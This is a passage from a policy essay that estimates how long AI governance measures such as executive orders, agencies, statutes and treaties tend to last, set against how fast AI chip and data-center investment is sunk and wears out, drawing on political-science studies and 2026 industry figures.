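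The main duties in Biden's AI order belonged to the more fragile group. A requirement to report test results works only while someone enforces it, and it leaves little behind when it ends. Modern orders are generally more like this than older ones. Until the early 1950s most executive orders directly affected government property or staff, but since the Reagan administration only about one in five has. An average that goes back to 1937 therefore probably overstates how durable today's orders are.

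Counting only formal revocations can understate or overstate how much orders change. It understates change by missing smaller alterations. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents alter existing orders, presidents changed half of all the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. Most amendments were modest, and fewer than 1% essentially rewrote the order.

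Thrower's data also include revocations that changed nothing. A single Reagan order in 1986 revoked more than 360 others, nearly a quarter of all the revocations in the data. Those orders would have counted as surviving until that day, although the White House called them obsolete or inactive, according to Lowande and Poznansky.

Recent presidents have revoked inherited orders more readily than average. In his first year George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders. Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. Trump's mass revocation in January 2025 was larger, although it was not limited to executive orders. If later presidents follow that example, they will revoke far more than 11% of the orders they inherit from the other party.

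### Agencies and programs

A 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 government agencies had ended, which supported political scientists' former view that agencies almost never do. But the study compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so it left out any that were created and abolished in between.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) corrected for this by following all 426 US agencies in the government's official manual that had started since 1946, apart from advisory bodies and a few other kinds. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) no longer existed. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, also gives 59%, though Lewis's own text gives 62%. The data cover 6,550 agency-years, so an agency's average risk of ending was about 3.8% a year. At that rate, about two in three agencies would last a decade.

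An agency's risk of being ended was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. The risk rose most, more than tripling, when full control passed from one party to the other. Agencies that Congress had created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

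These results give the American AI institute mixed prospects. It began without a statute of its own, and it faced full Republican control in 2025 and 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, so a Democratic Congress will share power with a Republican president from January 2027. Agencies in Lewis's data were much safer under divided government. Lewis would also count the institute as a survivor, because the study treats an agency as ended only if politicians abolish it along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. The institute got a new name and new priorities but stayed in the Commerce Department.

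Politicians often abolish agencies but rarely end the work those agencies do. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it set up a new board in the Transportation Department to continue the remaining work. There are exceptions, such as the Bureau of Mines, which lost most of its functions along with its name. Whether an AI oversight office closes or survives, as the renamed British institute has, therefore does not by itself show how much of its work continues.

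Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, suggest that politicians have reason to hesitate before closing an agency, because closing it is irreversible and building a replacement is expensive. By Schubert and Garfinkel's definition, then, repealing a governance gain can itself be hard to reverse. This makes repeal less likely, but more serious when it happens. A president can reissue an executive order in an afternoon, but rebuilding a team of experts who have moved to other jobs may take years.

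Federal programs face a risk similar to that of agencies. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied the 2,059 programs that the US government established between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that they found programs were often cut, altered or eliminated, especially when control of Congress changed parties. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik summarized their result as a 4% to 5% chance each year that a program would be changed or ended during its first decade, when programs are most vulnerable.

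The political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan looked at the content of laws as well as their age. According to Lowande and Poznansky's summary of their work, later lawmakers are more likely to change complex laws, whose effects were uncertain at the start. A future majority also has more reason to revisit laws that divided the legislature when it passed them. The EU AI Act is a complex law, and its main duties for high-risk uses were under revision before they applied.

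### Do powers gained in a crisis stay?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that US government power grows like a ratchet. The government takes on new powers in emergencies, such as the world wars and the Great Depression, and gives up only some of them afterward, so each crisis leaves it larger than it would otherwise have been. This conflicts with the usual picture of the asymmetry, in which rules are undone more easily than advances in AI capability. If Higgs is right, AI rules adopted after a frightening incident should tend to last, and premise 2 would be wrong for the rules that a surge of attention is most likely to produce.

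Governments end agencies as well as create them. Lewis found that the risk of an agency ending was more than twice as high in wartime as in peacetime, because presidents reorganize the government to fight. Program terminations also rose sharply in Reagan's first year, so a determined new administration can shrink the government it inherits.

The better evidence for Higgs is that functions usually outlive the agencies that perform them, and that the total numbers of agencies and active executive orders have grown for decades. But crises may not have caused that growth, and none of these studies compares powers adopted in an emergency with powers adopted in calm times. In the referendums Freitas-Groff studied, rejected policies also tended to stay rejected, and left-leaning and right-leaning policies were about equally persistent. This looks more like inertia than a force that makes government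 grow.

The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for Biden's AI reporting requirement, fits Higgs's theory very well. Congress passed it in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and it has outlasted that crisis by decades. The reporting requirement, however, lasted only fifteen months. Higgs's theory is thus a fair reason to expect that governments will keep the ability to intervene in AI, but it gives much less reason to expect that a particular duty on developers will last.

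### How far do these rates carry over to AI?

The table shows the records on a common yearly scale. The first three rates are simple averages calculated from the published figures, and the actual rates varied a good deal over time.

| What researchers followed | What counts as an ending | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| State policies that narrowly won a referendum | No longer in force 100 years later | 0.2% |
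| US executive orders, 1937–2021 | Formal revocation in the next full presidential term | 3% |
| US agencies that began after 1945 | Abolition, or a change of name, location and functions together | 4% |
| US programs that began in 1971–2003 | Any change or death in the first ten years | 4–5% |
| Nine AI governance gains, 2023–2026 | Repeal or replacement | 17% |

AI rules have probably ended faster than ordinary ones, but we don't know how much faster, and the difference could be chance. If AI rules ended at the ordinary rate of 4% a year, we would expect about 0.7 endings over the nine gains' combined 17.4 years. There were three, and the chance of three or more would be only about 3%. If Colorado's new law counts as a continuation of the old one, there were two, and the chance of two or more would be about 15%. Both percentages assume that the endings were independent, but one administration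 carried out both outright repeals, so they overstate the evidence that AI rules are different.

For a new AI statute, 4% to 10% a year seems a reasonable range. The long records support the lower figure, and the short AI record is a reason to go above it. The rate should be higher for an executive order that passes to a president of the other party, and probably for a company's promise. None of these datasets covers voluntary commitments, but Freitas-Groff's best guess, a very uncertain one, was that corporate policies persist less than laws. Nearly all of the evidence is American, so it may be a poor guide to the EU, where changing a law takes the agreement of many governments.

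A law can last without being enforced. *Persistent unilateral action*, a formal model of executive policy, gives the example of the Obama Justice Department's lax stance on cannabis, which the Trump administration failed to abandon. The federal ban remained law throughout, so counting repeals would miss the lack of enforcement. The paper's explanation is that a president's action can change which interest groups are powerful, and so persist under a successor who opposes it. Lax enforcement of an AI law could likewise become hard to reverse after a few years, even if the law itself never changed. California's SB 53, for example, could remain law indefinitely and still achieve little if the state never brought a case under it.

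Some rules had little effect to begin with. Grossmann (2024), in *Will Trump have unilateral power or just pretend he does*, describes Lowande's finding that presidents often use unilateral action to claim credit rather than to change policy. Revoking such an order loses only the credit. A repeal's effect can be judged by what companies or agencies did differently because of the rule, and whether they stopped.

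The time scale matters even more. A half-life of 50 years is worth much less to someone who thinks the next five years will decide how AI turns out than to someone who has won a pension law. In discussing the paper, Freitas-Groff similarly noted that for people who expect AI to upend everything, that upheaval may limit how long a policy matters.

A rule is less likely to be repealed over a short period than a long one. A rule with a 4% yearly risk of repeal has an 82% chance of lasting five years, and one with a 10% risk has a 59% chance. But the short-term risk for AI rules is higher than the century-long averages imply, because all of them are still young. Programs were most vulnerable when they were young, and the effect of winning a referendum faded fastest in the early years.

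Delay becomes a bigger threat when time is short. Over five years, a 4% yearly risk of repeal would reduce a rule's expected time in force by about 10%. The EU's proposed delay of up to 16 months to its duties for high-risk AI systems would take up as much as 27% of the same period.

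## What makes a governance gain last, and is lasting always good?

A new AI statute might face a 4% to 10% risk of repeal each year, but that range covers rules of very different designs. The people who write a rule and campaign for it can influence its legal form, who pays for it and which politicians support it, each of which can raise or lower the risk. Making a rule more durable usually means taking longer to pass it or having it require less.

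### Statutes and executive action

The American AI institute was created without a statute, but Congress may now pass one. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the institute in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, twice the maximum the institute could receive for 2026. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the office would need. A statute would prevent a president from closing the office unilaterally, but a future Congress could still underfund it, since authorizing a sum doesn't oblige anyone to provide it.

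The reporting requirement in Biden's order shows how much the legal basis matters. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to implement it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how to govern AI under uncertainty, estimate that the burden amounted to about five companies each sending one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea when the department asked for comments, although some conservatives objected to its use of the Defense Production Act. Despite the light burden and the companies' acceptance, the department abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's order.

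But statutes take longer to win. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advocates can get an executive order now with a 20% yearly risk of repeal, or a statute in two years with a 5% yearly risk. Over ten years, the order would be in force for about 4.5 years on average and the statute for 6.7. Over five years, the order would average 3.4 years and the statute 2.9. Someone who expects the next few years to settle how AI turns out has reason to take the order and ask for the statute as well.

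### Rules in several places at once

California, New York and the EU all expect developers of the most advanced models to write down how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice calls for more detail and sometimes requires companies to send the documents to a regulator, while the two states mostly require publication. A company that has to write such a plan for the EU anyway would save little if California repealed its law.

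If each of the three rules independently had a 10% chance of being lost each year, the chance of losing all three within five years would be about 7%. But one federal law could override both state laws at once. If the two state laws could only be lost together, the chance of losing all three rules would rise to about 17%.

Congress has considered such a law more than once. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have preempted state laws and codified existing federal programs (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Those programs included the AI institute, so the bill would have made one governance gain more durable and suspended others.

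### Groups with a reason to defend the rule

Airline deregulation is an example of a reform that created its own defenders. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) recounts how deregulation abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had argued for the old system. Competition bankrupted the airlines that had gained most from regulation, and new airlines appeared that depended on the new system. Companies also invested in routes that made sense only without the old controls. These changes left hardly anyone in a position to bring the old system back.

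Kelman was drawing on a book by Patashnik, who studied what happened to major reforms after Congress passed them. Most eroded, often because later policies defeated their purpose without repealing them. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik said that organized groups matter more to a policy's survival than public opinion does. Polls taken when a law passes are a poor guide to how long it will last. Durable policies tend to create groups with a stake in them and lead companies to make investments that pay off only if the policy continues.

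AI rules could do the same. The Illinois law and the White House accord both call for outside auditors, who would lose business if the requirement disappeared. A developer that has already paid for a compliance team may want new competitors to have to pay for one too. Colorado's first AI act never built this kind of support, because the legislature replaced it before companies had to comply.

In other respects, AI safety rules look like policies that tend not to last. Patashnik and Weaver (2020) argue in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* that analysts should judge in advance whether a policy will strengthen or undermine its own support. One warning sign, Patashnik said in the interview, is a policy that spreads its benefits thinly and imposes large, early losses on a particular group. A few rich companies know exactly what a safety rule costs them, but nobody can point to the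 catastrophe it prevented. Leicht (2024) similarly argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that rules aimed at future dangers bring paperwork now and benefits later.

Advocates can help a rule last by giving it some visible early benefits. When Republicans attacked President Obama's health care law, its ban on charging sick people higher premiums survived, but Congress repealed several of the cost controls that economists had considered most important. An AI law that gives people something they notice, such as Colorado's right to have a person review an automated decision, may find more defenders than one that only requires reports.

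### What remains after a repeal

A rule's results can also outlast the rule, which Lowande and Poznansky call outcome immutability. Published methods are the easiest results to keep, as the guidance commissioned under Biden's order showed.

Trained staff are easier to lose. Leicht considers the AI safety institutes the main success of the first two years of AI policy, because they built expertise and credibility without provoking much opposition. But that expertise is lost when staff leave, and AI companies pay far more than governments do. In June 2026, a Supreme Court ruling also ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission. A reader commenting on Bullock (2026), a shorter version of *Radical Optionality*, thinks this makes it very hard to build up expert staff there.

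Monitoring equipment falls in between. If a law required data centers to install devices that recorded how their chips were used, the devices would remain after a repeal, and a later government could restart monitoring without paying for them again. But the owners could switch them off in the meantime.

### Treaties and verification

A country has more to lose by leaving a treaty than by repealing a national law, because other countries may stop complying too. Verification helps treaties last by easing the fear that rivals are cheating. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors checked that the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty and left it in 2019, after 31 years in force, but its withdrawal did not restore the destroyed missiles.

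No comparable treaty limits how powerful AI systems may become. The closest counterpart is probably joint testing of new models by the British and American institutes, which either government could stop at any time. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, found that most considered robust global governance by the end of the decade highly desirable but much less likely. A treaty may be the most durable gain available, but campaigners who hold out for one could get nothing.

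### Support from both parties

According to Patashnik, Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that the whole majority party supported than one backed by half of each party. By that standard, the AI measures of 2026 look safer than Biden's order did. The bill for the AI institute had no opponents in committee. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that senators from both parties proposed in October reporting requirements for the Defense Department's large AI contractors.

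Winning the other party's votes usually means weakening the bill. If the concessions halve the risk of repeal from 10% to 5% a year, the rule's expected time in force over the first ten years rises from 6.5 to 8 years. The deal is then worth making if the concessions reduce the rule's yearly benefit by less than about a fifth. If only the first five years count, the limit is about a tenth.

### Building capacity first

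Winter and Bullock argue that governments should focus on building the capacity to regulate AI well and avoid heavy rules for now, a strategy they call radical optionality. They base it on the assumptions that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that building the institutions for it takes years, so governments cannot wait until the need is obvious.

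Their first priority is information. Companies would send sensitive reports to a federal office and publish what they safely can, and independent auditors would later check whether the companies followed their own safety plans. The law would also protect employees who report a serious danger, even if their company had broken no law. The government would hire more AI experts, test more models and help companies protect their model weights from theft. Some stricter rules could be written in advance and take effect only after a specified trigger.

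The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on it. They argue that, given the stakes, even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth funding. Their argument is more persuasive for money than for political capital, which they also want governments to use freely. Twenty million dollars is trivial to the US government, but Congress passes few laws, and a bill on hiring experts may displace a stronger one.

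A rule that places little burden on companies is probably less likely to be repealed, because they have little reason to attack it. But nobody has much reason to defend it either, as with the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule. A bigger problem is that an agency's capacity constrains AI only if someone uses it, so a well-informed agency may last for decades and change very little if presidents refuse to act.

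A government might also act too readily. Winter and Bullock concede that regulators given new powers may see problems that are not there. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of the powers they propose are only for gathering information. They left out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its political enemies. They cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government seems to them to have misused powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in contract talks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also warns that detailed monitoring of how people use AI could lead to abuses of their rights. If a governance capacity lasts, later governments will inherit it, whatever their aims.

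### Do weak rules lead to stronger ones?

Weak rules are appealing partly because they might lead to stricter ones. Dickens (2026) asks whether they do in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*. Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, and thinks weak rules alone can do little to prevent extinction.

Weak rules might still help bring about a ban. Governments need to know who can build advanced AI before they can stop anyone, and this takes some monitoring of developers or hardware. Published safety tests and protection for whistleblowers make it more likely that the public will hear about frightening behavior in time. Politicians may also get used to regulating AI, but they may instead decide that they have already dealt with the problem, which Dickens calls regulation fatigue. Working on weak rules also leaves less time for strong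 ones, though publicly supporting a bill like SB 53 takes hardly any.

Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of this question through the foot-in-the-door technique, which means asking for something small so that the person will later agree to something larger. The most rigorous relevant research Dickens found was a 1983 review of many such experiments, which reported mixed results, with the small request sometimes making people less likely to agree to the larger one. Another review, *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in whether people agreed. These experiments also concern individuals, whereas a legislature has members who change and lobbyists who respond to the first law.

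Climate policy is a closer comparison, and more encouraging. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world’s largest emitters*, studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found that other climate policies consistently came before carbon pricing. An earlier working-paper version looked at countries that eventually adopted a national carbon price and reported that all of them did so late in the sequence. This finding can't show that the weaker policies caused the stronger one, because it leaves out countries that adopted weak policies and stopped there. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* uses California and Germany to suggest how early policies might lead to stronger ones, by building coalitions and reducing costs, provided they don't lock in something bad.

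A weak policy can also draw support away from a strong one. In an experiment reported in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019), about 70% of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option. According to Carnegie Mellon University, support fell to 55% when participants could also choose to enroll households in green energy plans by default. The effect also appeared among alumni of a public policy school, most of whom wrongly thought the default plans would cut emissions more than the tax.

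Both patterns could occur with AI. Illinois required audits after California had required only published plans, which looks like a step up, though more capable models may have prompted it. A weak measure seems most likely to substitute for a stronger one when it sounds like a complete answer. With a reporting duty, someone clearly still has to act on the reports. People could more easily believe that a "safety accord" with auditors and board committees has solved the problem. Dickens concludes that weak rules are good and strong rules much better, but is somewhat unsure which deserve more effort now.

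### Does attention protect rules?

Freitas-Groff found that policies which attracted more interest persisted somewhat less, so continuing attention may not protect a policy from repeal. Attention also tends to fade whatever campaigners do. In 1972 Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first few people notice a problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and enthusiasm, and later realizes how much solving it would require. Interest gradually declines, and in the final stage the issue gets less attention than at its peak but usually more than before its discovery.

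Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on the US government by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when it created, replaced or abolished an organization. In nearly every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity after the peak was on average 66% higher than before it, though the general growth of government may explain part of the increase. The government also replaced organizations more often than it abolished them. These results suggest that a burst of public attention can create institutions that outlast it.

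A governance gain may therefore depend more on a small group that keeps watching it than on a worried public. Patashnik stresses that activists have to monitor how officials carry out a law, because opponents keep fighting in courts and agencies after they lose the vote. Wide public attention is more useful for passing a new rule or stopping a visible attack such as the 2025 moratorium.

Some people in AI safety worried in 2023 that the warnings had come too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, by 2028 the public would have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and talk of extinction would look silly. Leaders would then be hardest to persuade just as the danger became real. Leicht thought this had begun by 2024 with warnings about biological weapons. Advocates had given some officials an exaggerated sense of urgency, and lost credibility when studies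 suggested that current models posed limited risk.

The fear that warnings about AI would prove false and people would stop listening has mostly turned out to be wrong so far. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that an August incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek language on containing AI systems in a federal bill. The public hasn't lost interest in the warnings either. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

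These polls measure concern, and Buchanan's figure of 1% shows how little that concern affected votes. A prediction of a specific disaster by a specific date could still fail and embarrass whoever made it. But the scenario people feared in 2023 depended on AI coming to seem harmless, and it has come to seem more dangerous instead.

### When a durable rule is a mistake

The mechanisms that protect good rules also protect bad ones, and opponents of regulation can use a statute to make their victory last. Winter and Bullock opposed the 2025 moratorium partly because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or to pass substantial federal rules in its place.

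A rule that is sensible when it passes may also soon be outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months DeepSeek had built R1 on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. Lawmakers would have needed a new bill to change the threshold. The EU AI Act has a similar problem, because it regulates "models" and companies often cannot tell whether modifying an existing model creates a new one. Winter and Bullock give an older example, a 1992 law on home audio recording that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once.

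Groups may defend a rule for bad reasons. A large developer that has already paid to comply may support a rule because it keeps smaller competitors out. To the public, this would look much like the industry support that makes a rule last. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) argues for AI rules that develop along with the technology, instead of rigid provisions written once. It acknowledges that this approach also risks capture by industry, since every revision is another chance to lobby.

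Nuclear power is the usual example of the harm that accumulating rules can do. Winter and Bullock write that overregulation arguably prevented cheap, clean electricity, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear power would have avoided. How much of this to blame on regulation is disputed. American utilities canceled reactors in the 1970s and 1980s partly because interest rates were high and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast. Many projects were also badly managed, and some of the new safety rules were introduced in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

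If the critics are even partly right, a rule can also do irreversible harm. Repealing nuclear regulations today would not make up for the plants that utilities never built, or bring back the people who died from pollution. The asymmetry argument treats rules as reversible, but their effects, good or bad, are not always reversible.

Being able to correct a rule matters most when nobody knows what the right rule is. Most of the experts in *Governing rapid technological change* expected AI to outpace governments over the next decade. Some of their comments reflected the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control when it is new and people don't yet understand its effects, and much harder to change by the time they do.

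One compromise is to make some parts of a rule harder to change than others. A statute could establish an agency and a duty to report, while letting the agency update technical thresholds. Winter and Bullock favor this approach for the definition of a "frontier model", the kind of advanced model that strict rules should cover. The risk, for people worried about repeal, is that a hostile administration could raise the threshold until the law covered nobody, without a vote in Congress. The statute could limit this risk by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and by setting a minimum number of leading developers that the rule must cover.

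## How much of the computing investment is sunk, and how fast does it wear out?

AI chips go out of use without anyone intervening, whereas a rule lasts until somebody changes it. Companies will probably stop using most of today's chips within five to eight years, though the buildings and power equipment around them can last for decades. Much of the computing capacity reported in the news also hasn't been built yet. Investment in hardware is therefore only partly irreversible.

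### Spent, committed and announced

A sunk cost is spending that nobody can recover. Only money already spent is fully sunk, but news reports about AI investment often combine it with money that companies have signed contracts to spend and money they have only said they will spend.

*Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, July 2026) reports that the large technology companies have spent more than $1 trillion so far and gives a forecast of $745 billion for 2026 alone. The companies could still have cut much of that $745 billion in January, but most of it is sunk by December.

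A company can get a little of its money back by selling used chips. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of building AI systems from discarded hardware, tracked prices on eBay. By March 2026 the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, sold for about $1,900, or 84% less than when it was new. The older V100 sold for $60, a fall of more than 99%. The buyer can still run the chip, so selling it doesn't eliminate the computing capacity.

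Commitments are now much larger than past spending. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October, according to a Bloomberg count described in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is rent on leases that haven't started, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Some of it, such as Alphabet's content deals, has nothing to do with data centers.

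Alphabet's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $80.6 billion of capital spending in the first half of the year. At the end of June, the company also had $811 billion of purchase commitments and similar obligations, about ten times that amount. Only $200.7 billion of these obligations was short-term. Alphabet had committed a further $85.2 billion to leases that it cannot cancel, which start between 2026 and 2031 and run for up to 26 years.

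The sunk part of a contract is the least a company would have to pay to get out of it, which could be most of the price. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) warns that if demand falls short, technology companies could be left paying for capacity that is "difficult to shed". Oracle alone has $260 billion of leases that have yet to begin. These generally run for 15 to 19 years and may outlast its contracts with customers. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) says companies could in theory renegotiate their commitments. But it also reports that Morgan Stanley found suppliers and developers can borrow against these commitments and start building before the technology companies pay anything, so a company that backed out would leave others with debts and half-finished buildings.

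The asymmetry argument depends on whether the computing capacity will exist, not on whether a company can get its money back. If a government banned new AI data centers, Oracle might still owe years of rent, so that money would be sunk, but nobody could train a model in the empty buildings.

Announced projects are the easiest investments to reverse. In 2025 Alphabet announced a $40 billion project for three data centers in Texas and committed $15 billion to a project in India, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. A company can shrink or drop such a project at little cost until it buys land and signs contracts. Headline totals that include these plans therefore overstate how much investment is sunk.

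### Why companies keep running what they have paid for

Sunk costs still affect later decisions because they leave behind equipment that is cheap to run. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 chip costs about $25,000 and draws 700 watts. As an illustration, if cooling and other equipment raise the draw to one kilowatt and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the chip all year costs about $700, compared with $5,000 a year for the purchase price spread over five years.

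A buyer needs to expect at least $5,700 a year from the chip, but someone who already owns it makes money by running it for anything above $700 a year. Both figures would be higher if the example included staff, repairs and rent. A tax or a fall in prices that would have prevented the purchase may therefore not stop a company from using a chip it already owns.

The owners also have a reason to lobby against limits. Patashnik's point that policies last when companies have invested in reliance on them applies to the absence of rules too. A company that owes rent until the 2040s has more to lose from a limit on training than it had before it signed the lease, and so do its lenders and suppliers. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) argue in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* that the complexity of digital technology as a whole creates ratchet effects that individuals can hardly reverse on their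 own.

### How long each part lasts

The table gives rough lifetimes for the main parts of the investment.

| Part of the investment | How long it stays in use |
|---|---|
| AI chips, for training the largest models | About 4 years after release |
| AI chips, in companies' accounts | 5 to 6 years |
| AI chips, for rent from large cloud companies | 7 to 9 years after release |
| Cooling systems | About 20 years |
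| Power equipment on the site | About 25 years |
| Data-center buildings | Leases often run 15 to 30 years |
| Chip factories | Decades, with new machines |

As chips age, owners move them from training the largest models to easier work, such as running finished models. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to its last known use in training one of the ten largest models. For five recent designs, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5.

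Cloud companies keep renting chips out for much longer. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud business shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's cloud business retired the V100 after eight. Neither company retired its chips because they had stopped working. Both figures count from the chip's launch, but cloud companies install a design over several years, so the typical chip was in use for less time.

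For the other parts, the best figures come from a public supercomputer in France. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the supercomputer's operators use chips intensively for five or six years, then for several more in lighter work. The paper assumes that the cooling system lasts 20 years and the power equipment 25. Commercial operators may replace equipment sooner, but their sites can also house several generations of chips. A site's grid connection may be its most valuable part, since a new one can take years to get.

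Chip factories last even longer, though their owners keep replacing the machines inside. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still runs factories it opened in the 1990s, which make older kinds of chips. A factory built for AI chips could outlast the AI boom and later make chips for cars or phones.

Goedecke writes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that land, power, cooling and similar items account for 30% to 50% of a data center's cost, and that servers, including the chips, account for the rest. So at least half of the money goes into the servers, which wear out fastest.

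### The dispute over chip depreciation

Investors have argued since late 2025 about whether AI chips really last five or six years. Companies depreciate a chip, meaning they spread its cost over its expected life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 to reported costs each year if the company expects it to last four years, and $5,000 if it expects eight. Assuming a longer life makes annual profits look higher, but doesn't change the chip or what the company paid for it.

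Investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts a chip's useful life at one to three years, because better chips arrive quickly and heavy use wears chips out. In 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own estimate, according to the National Law Review. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the companies' estimates reasonable and thinks the accounting rules are a bigger problem.

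There is little evidence that chips physically fail within three years. Goedecke traced one popular version of the claim to a social media post quoting an anonymous Google employee, and found better data on Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of the chips in its best-cooled section still worked after three years.

Another common figure, that 9% of chips fail each year, comes from Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model, but Zeoli explains that Meta had counted interruptions to the training run, most of which don't require a new chip. A computing center in Illinois that recorded actual replacements had a rate of 0.36% a year for A100s and 0.82% for H100s. Those rates are based on only six replaced chips, and the H100s had been running for less than five months, so they are weak evidence of how often older chips fail.

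The stronger case for a short chip life is economic. Brightman, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026), counts hardware as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers the purchase price, the running costs and the cost of capital. That test is sensible for an investor, but it includes the purchase price, which shouldn't affect whether a company keeps running a chip it has already paid for. A chip can therefore be a failed investment and still be well worth running. Burry could be right about profits even if the chips stay in use for eight years.

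The rental market in 2026 has supported the longer estimates of chip life. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by spring customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, although most observers had expected rental prices to fall steeply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% that year. But old chips are worth keeping because capacity is scarce, and a glut could quickly change that.

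### What happens if installation stops

If companies suddenly stopped installing AI chips, how long today's capacity lasted would depend on how long chips work and how old the installed chips already were. Their age would depend on how fast installations had been growing.

Let yearly installations grow at a continuous rate *g*, and let every chip work for exactly *L* years. Today's working capacity is everything installed in the last *L* years, which is proportional to 1 − e^(−gL). After *t* more years, the only chips still working are those that were less than *L* − *t* years old when installation stopped. The share of today's capacity still working is therefore:

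(1 − e^(−g(L−t))) / (1 − e^(−gL))

With the illustrative values *g* = 0.8 and *L* = 5, about 93% of the capacity still works after two years, 56% after four and none after five. Epoch AI's more current *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, which makes *g* about 0.92. The table shows the results for three possible lifetimes, with a no-growth case for comparison.

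| Growth before the stop | Chip life | Working after 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| *g* = 0.8 (illustrative) | 5 years | 93% | 56% | 0% |
| *g* = 0.92 (current) | 3 years | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| *g* = 0.92 (current) | 5 years | 95% | 61% | 0% |
| *g* = 0.92 (current) | 8 years | Over 99% | 98% | 84% |

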